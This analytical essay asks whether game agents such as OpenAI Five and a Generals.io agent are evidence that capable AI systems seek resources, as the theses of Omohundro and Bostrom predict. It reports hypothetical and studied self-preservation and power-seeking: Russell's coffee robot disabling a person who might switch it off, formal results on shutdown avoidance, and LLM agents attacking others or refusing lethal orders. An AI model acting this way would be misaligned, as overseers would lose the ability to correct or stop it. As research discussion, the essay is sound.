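Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate human players, using 16,320 games that included at least one highly rated player. They then improved it through self-play, with and without a shaped reward that compared its land, army and castles with its opponent's. Without shaping, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering its army and launching attacks that experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. The shaped agent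 won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one.

The shaped reward was potential-based, the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best strategy unchanged. It still produced a very different style of play, because the proof concerns only the best strategy and neither agent had found it. After limited training, the reward can determine which imperfect strategy an agent ends up with. A shaped reward that is harmless in theory can therefore make an agent accumulate more than it otherwise would, and in this game the accumulation made it stronger.

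The agent rewarded only for winning also did some gathering, since it collected its army before attacking. But its training started from human games, in which players do the same, so this is weak evidence that it learned on its own that gathering is useful.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a new agent from random parameters, without human games, and rewarded it only with 1 for winning and −1 for losing. After seven days on four graphics processors, it finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site. It also beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

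Two players who move at random rarely capture each other's generals on a full-sized map, so the reward gave the agent too little to learn from. Straka and colleagues made the task easier by starting with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, then widened the distance in stages until it was 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against a random opponent. At the shortest distances, a game can end before extra land has produced many troops, so the agent probably learned to attack before it learned to expand.

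The earlier agent used both human games and a shaped reward but only reached the top 25 players. It also had a different kind of network and trained for just 36 hours on one graphics processor, so its result doesn't show that the extra help held it back.

Given the game's rules, the final win-only agent almost certainly gathers resources. A general produces one unit every two turns, or 25 in 50 turns, and each ordinary square a player owns produces one every 50 turns. A player with a general and 25 ordinary squares therefore raises troops twice as fast as one with only a general. A castle produces as much as a general, so it replaces the troops used to capture it in 80 to 100 turns. An agent that ignored land could hardly beat the strongest human players most of the time.

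Gathering resources in order to win is easier to learn in Generals.io than in Dota 2. Land produces troops automatically, and troops capture generals, so there are few steps between gathering and winning. In Dota 2, a hero has to compete for last hits, save enough gold for an item and then use the item in fights that may decide the game half an hour later. The win-only agent in Generals.io is good evidence that training on victory alone can produce skilful expansion in a game that rewards expansion directly. It is weaker evidence of how much gold a win-only version of OpenAI Five would have collected.

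## Is OpenAI Five evidence that capable agents seek resources?

OpenAI Five is at best weak evidence that capable agents seek resources, because OpenAI rewarded it for collecting gold. The case still has some value because people chose to reward gold, OpenAI Five did some things that had no reward of their own, and a reward for gold can leave an agent with habits its designers did not want.

### The thesis

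In the best-known early statement of the idea, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves from harm, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. On this view, a system with a harmless goal could still cause harm.

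The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost everything else. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, acquiring resources is one of these intermediate goals because, whatever its final goal, an agent can turn time, space, matter and energy into computer hardware, backups and protection.

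The thesis is therefore about agents that gather resources for the sake of something else. A simple inequality shows why that is hard to see in OpenAI Five. Suppose that collecting some gold raises the chance of winning by Δp, that winning is worth V to the agent, and that the agent also gets a direct reward R for the gold. Collecting it takes time the agent could have spent on something else, worth C. Gathering is then worthwhile when:

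V × Δp + R > C

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources even without being rewarded for them directly, because resources raise the chance of achieving many different goals. OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for every unit of gold, so that reward could explain why it gathered gold.

### The objection from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued against the idea that capable agents seek resources. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the definition doesn't specify which goal. Natural selection gave animals instincts to survive and reproduce. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give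 them.

The essay supports this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The elephants are decent evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate others. They are much weaker evidence about resource-seeking, since both male and female elephants spend their days looking for food. An agent can gather a lot without wanting to dominate anyone, and OpenAI Five's gold is relevant to gathering rather than dominance.

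The essay led to a public argument among AI researchers, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, but a person nearby will switch it off first with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it can disable the person without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. Disabling the person is therefore the best plan whenever p is above zero. In Parlons Futur's reproduction of the exchange, Russell stressed that this needs no built-in survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

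LeCun replied that only a very careless designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This objection differs from the one in the essay because LeCun accepts here that a goal can make self-protection useful, and relies on designers to counteract the tendency. That position is compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive.

Russell's example is a proof about a made-up situation, and it depends on there being almost no penalty for disabling the person. If the penalty is c, the robot should do it only if p is greater than c. We need experiments to find out how often real situations meet that condition, and whether a trained agent would notice when they do. OpenAI Five seems at first to be such an experiment.

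### The reward explains most of the farming

One answer is that OpenAI Five gathered gold because OpenAI rewarded it for gold, so the case shows nothing about agents in general.

Under the published reward weights, even with the longest horizon OpenAI used, early gold was worth far more to the agent for its direct reward than for its effect on winning. The agent would therefore have farmed even if gold had not helped it win. The two incentives became comparable only late in the game.

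OpenAI Five's early farming was almost certain whether or not instrumental convergence is true, so it is very weak evidence for the thesis. Its late farming is slightly better evidence, but the gold reward could still account for it.

The rewards don't necessarily explain everything OpenAI Five did with resources, because an agent still has to discover how to earn them. The clearest example is Roshan, the creature that teams kill to get the Aegis. The Aegis brought a large reward, but early in training the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, and according to Berner and colleagues, by the time they were strong enough they would already have learned never to go near it. OpenAI solved this by setting Roshan's health at random in training games, anywhere from zero to full, so that the heroes sometimes met a Roshan they could kill easily.

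OpenAI Five also missed a lot of gold that it would have been rewarded for collecting. At one stage all five heroes crowded into a single lane, and even the final version left creeps standing in its own neutral camps. The reward therefore explains well why OpenAI Five generally collected gold, but it is a poor guide to how much it collected and where.

### The designers knew that gold was useful

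Berner and colleagues say they rewarded things that "humans playing the game generally agree to be good", such as gaining resources and killing enemies. On another reading, then, the case is evidence that resources are widely useful, but it was people who discovered this, not the agent.

OpenAI's engineers rewarded gold as a means to winning, because they believed that collecting it made a win more likely. Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to reason this way. But here the engineers did the reasoning, and nobody in the debate doubts that humans value resources as means.

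The results only partly confirm that the engineers were right about gold. Agents learned much faster with the shaped reward than without it, but OpenAI did not report a run with only the gold reward removed, so most of the speedup may have come from the other rewards.

A bigger difficulty is that gold can be useful for many ways of winning without being useful for many goals. A team that plans to attack early and a team that plans a long game both want gold, but both are trying to destroy the enemy Ancient, whereas instrumental convergence concerns agents whose final goals differ. A proper test in Dota 2 would give separate agents unrelated goals, such as keeping one hero alive, seeing as much of the map as possible or destroying a particular tower, and would not reward any of them for gold. If most of them learned to farm, that would be evidence of convergence. Berner and colleagues report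 no experiment of this kind.

Gold is also useful in Dota 2 because Valve designed it to be, whereas the general argument about matter and energy rests on physics. Success in a game built around an economy cannot show that the rest of the world works the same way.

### What the agents did without a reward

The best evidence for emergent resource-seeking comes from cases in which agents received no direct reward for acquiring resources. OpenAI Five's play includes only a few partial cases, such as leaving gold to its strongest heroes and giving up its own safe lane to disrupt the enemy's. Both habits soon led to kills, towers or a lead in gold, all of which OpenAI rewarded. They show that the agent could learn indirect ways to earn reward, but not whether it would have sought gold if it had been rewarded only for winning.

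Agents rewarded only for winning avoid this problem, because they get no direct reward for gathering resources. OpenAI trained some, but they are of limited use here because it published no gold figures for them. The agent that beat the best human players of Generals.io was also rewarded only for winning, and it is much stronger evidence, since it could hardly have beaten them without taking land. In μRTS, however, some agents rewarded only for winning did well by attacking almost immediately and harvesting very little.

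These results fit the inequality better than they fit a general drive to acquire resources. Agents learned to gather when it helped them win and they could discover that it did, and some skipped gathering when a rush was enough to win. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which is only the claim that resources are useful for most goals, because resources are less useful against a weak opponent.

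OpenAI's five-a-side agent rewarded only for winning had help besides the shopping scripts in learning what gold was for. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI randomly varied each hero's starting gold, experience and level in training. Some games therefore began with one team slightly richer than the other, which should have made it easier for the network to learn that richer teams win more often. An agent without this help might have taken much longer to learn this, or never learned it.

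Experiments with language models have the opposite weakness. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had several models control characters in a simulated world. The characters used up energy and died when it ran out, and they could gather, share, reproduce or attack one another. The researchers had not programmed them to survive. When energy was plentiful, they shared it. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. When the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure from across a lethal zone, compliance fell from 100% to 33%.

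That behaviour is striking because the systems had no reward for energy in the experiment. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people struggling to stay alive, so they may have picked up evolved human drives second-hand. OpenAI Five learned almost entirely from its own games, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, but it was rewarded for gold. Only the game agents trained from random parameters and rewarded solely for winning avoid both problems, and they have played only games in which resources are an obvious way to win.

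### Can a means turn into an end?

Rewarding an agent for a means to a goal can make it pursue the means even when doing so no longer serves the goal. In the inequality, this happens when Δp is zero or negative but R alone is greater than C, so the agent gathers anyway. OpenAI wanted a program that won, so such gathering would be a defect.

The reward could favour collecting gold even when the gold did little to help the team win. Suppose a hero has bought everything on its scripted shopping list by minute 45, so that more gold is of little use except for buyback. With team spirit at 1, another 1,000 gold still earns each hero a reward of about 0.12. The difference between winning and losing is worth 10, so an agent maximising its reward would accept a drop of up to 1.2 percentage points in its chance of an immediate win in exchange for that gold, and it could make the same trade repeatedly.

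Signs of the problem would include continuing to farm after the agent could have ended the game, collecting creeps while its own base was falling, and farming just as much after buying every item as before. Berner and colleagues report none of these, and OpenAI Five's quick win in the second game against OG is evidence against the problem.

The first game against OG is harder to interpret. About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row, gathered in the middle lane and estimated a 95% chance of winning. The game lasted another 20 minutes. OpenAI Five may have kept farming when it could have finished the game, but a strong team can also defend its base for a long time from a losing position. Berner and colleagues do not report how much gold OpenAI Five collected in those 20 minutes or whether it passed up chances to attack. The replays are public, so someone could check.

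A more direct test would put the trained network in an artificial position where the enemy Ancient is nearly dead and undefended, with a wave of creeps next to it. If the heroes stopped to kill the creeps first, they would be delaying the win to gather resources. Researchers could vary how much gold the creeps gave and how risky the delay was. OpenAI did not report a test like this.

How the habit arose would also matter, because a habit learned in training can outlast the conditions that produced it. Avoiding Roshan made sense while the heroes were weak, but they kept doing it when they were strong and it was a mistake. Some of the guided agents in μRTS kept harvesting everything before they built an army, although their reward did not favour it. This is the closest reported example of gathering that outlasted its purpose, and μRTS is a much simpler game than Dota 2.

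### Evolution also rewarded the means

The comparison with evolution is closer than Zador and LeCun's essay suggests. Natural selection depends on reproduction, but an animal cannot learn how to behave from how many descendants it has. It learns from hunger, pain and pleasure, which follow its actions within seconds or minutes. Hunger therefore serves much the same purpose as the gold reward in OpenAI Five's training, since both stand in for a result that comes too late and too rarely to learn from. A means can also become an end, as when many people keep eating sugar long after it has stopped doing them any good.

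The comparison supports the objectors in one important respect. According to OpenAI, the agent began farming after several hours of training, when it was still a very poor player. Its interest in gold therefore did not come with high intelligence, and the simplest explanation is that the reward produced it. An objector can reasonably say that drives come from whatever the training rewards, so a developer who does not want a drive should not reward it.

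But developers have reasons to reward resource-seeking. Berner and colleagues say that the extra rewards were important for successful training. A company that wants an agent to succeed at a long task will be tempted to reward progress along the way, and on many tasks gaining money, access or computing power looks like progress. The company can do this without wanting an agent that seeks resources. OpenAI rewarded gold because it was a practical way to train an agent to win.

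OpenAI's goal was to beat professional players, but the goal in the training code was a weighted sum of gold, towers, health and other things. This difference weakens the essay's claim that an AI system will serve whatever goals people set for it, because it is unclear which of the two goals the claim refers to.

Competition could make AI systems more likely to seek resources. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition among companies and militaries amounts to natural selection, and he expects it to make AI systems selfish and hungry for dominance. Human Progress, which describes his argument in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, disagrees and compares AI to a domesticated animal, which people shape to be cooperative and safe.

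OpenAI Five looks more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. OpenAI tracked each version's TrueSkill rating and undid some changes when it fell. No version survived because it had collected more gold than the others. The old versions used as practice opponents went through something closer to natural selection. Whenever the current agent beat one of them, the system made that version less likely to appear in later games. The old versions that stayed in regular use were therefore those that could still win, and gold helped them stay only if it helped them win.

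Training an AI resembles domesticating an animal in that people control the process, but OpenAI's own engineers chose to reward gold. Breeders have likewise often produced animals with strong appetites because they wanted them to grow quickly. Human control matters less here than what people want from the process and how carefully they check for side effects.

Unlike evolution, which cannot easily remove an instinct, OpenAI could have changed the gold weight by editing a number. It could also have reduced the weight gradually to zero once the agent was strong, much as it raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues do not report trying this. The experiment would have shown whether a skilled agent that had learned to farm for a reward would keep farming in order to win.

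### What the formal results require

Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to work out when power-seeking follows from an agent's goals alone. The simplest argument is based on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between a path that leads to one possible outcome and another that leads to three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will choose the second path three times out of four. The path with more options is therefore better for most goals, though not all.

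Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved general versions of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They showed that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Because the result is about optimal behaviour across possible goals, it does not establish which goal a real training process will produce, or that the trained agent will behave optimally.

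Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to model training more closely in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. They considered all the goals that would fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent ends up with one of them more or less at random. Under this and some further assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid being shut down when it meets a new situation. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of randomness, and training may instead favour some of these goals over others.

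The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to reach a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later, but he does not find a similar bias towards acquiring resources. One objection is that his models include no actions that resemble acquiring resources, so they could not have shown that it was useful.

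In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because one cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects it to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

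OpenAI Five meets few of the conditions in the counting argument. OpenAI chose its goal rather than drawing it at random from many possible goals. A game of Dota 2 also has only two final outcomes that matter, winning and losing, and gold changes their probabilities without adding new outcomes.

Gold usually gives a player more options, since it can buy any item in the shop. A human player who saves 2,000 gold can wait to see what the enemy does before choosing what to buy. OpenAI Five could not, because a script chose its items from a fixed list. For the network, extra gold meant getting the next item sooner or being able to afford buyback. The main formal reason to expect agents to value resources is that resources keep options open, and that reason hardly applied to OpenAI Five.

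In a zero-sum game, players have a different reason to gather resources. If a player can ignore extra gold, having it cannot reduce their best achievable chance of winning, so an ideal player would always accept free gold. Dota 2 nearly meets this condition, although killing a rich hero earns the enemy more than killing a poor one. Gold that the enemy might have collected is also worth taking or destroying, because whatever weakens one team helps the other. This argument assumes only that players want to win, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about random goals.

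The inequality applies to free gold, however, and gold in Dota 2 takes time to earn. Creeps arrive on a schedule, and a team that spends a minute killing them is not using that minute to attack towers. The inequality still determines whether farming is worthwhile, and an ideal player might sometimes do better to ignore the creeps and attack.

The schedule also limits how much the two teams can gain together from the lanes. They can't make more creeps appear by cooperating, so a large part of the economy is a contest for shares. OpenAI made the contest stricter by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. Outside games, people often become richer by trading, and an agent that seized everything within reach might lose partners it needed.

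Dota 2 comes closest to meeting Tarsney's condition. A team that destroys the enemy Ancient wins outright, and a team with more gold can use it to take still more of the map. An agent in that position has much more to gain from resources than one that can only improve its situation modestly. If a version of OpenAI Five rewarded only for winning learned to farm as well as the original, that would be good evidence that agents can discover the value of resources for themselves in a game where resources are unusually valuable.
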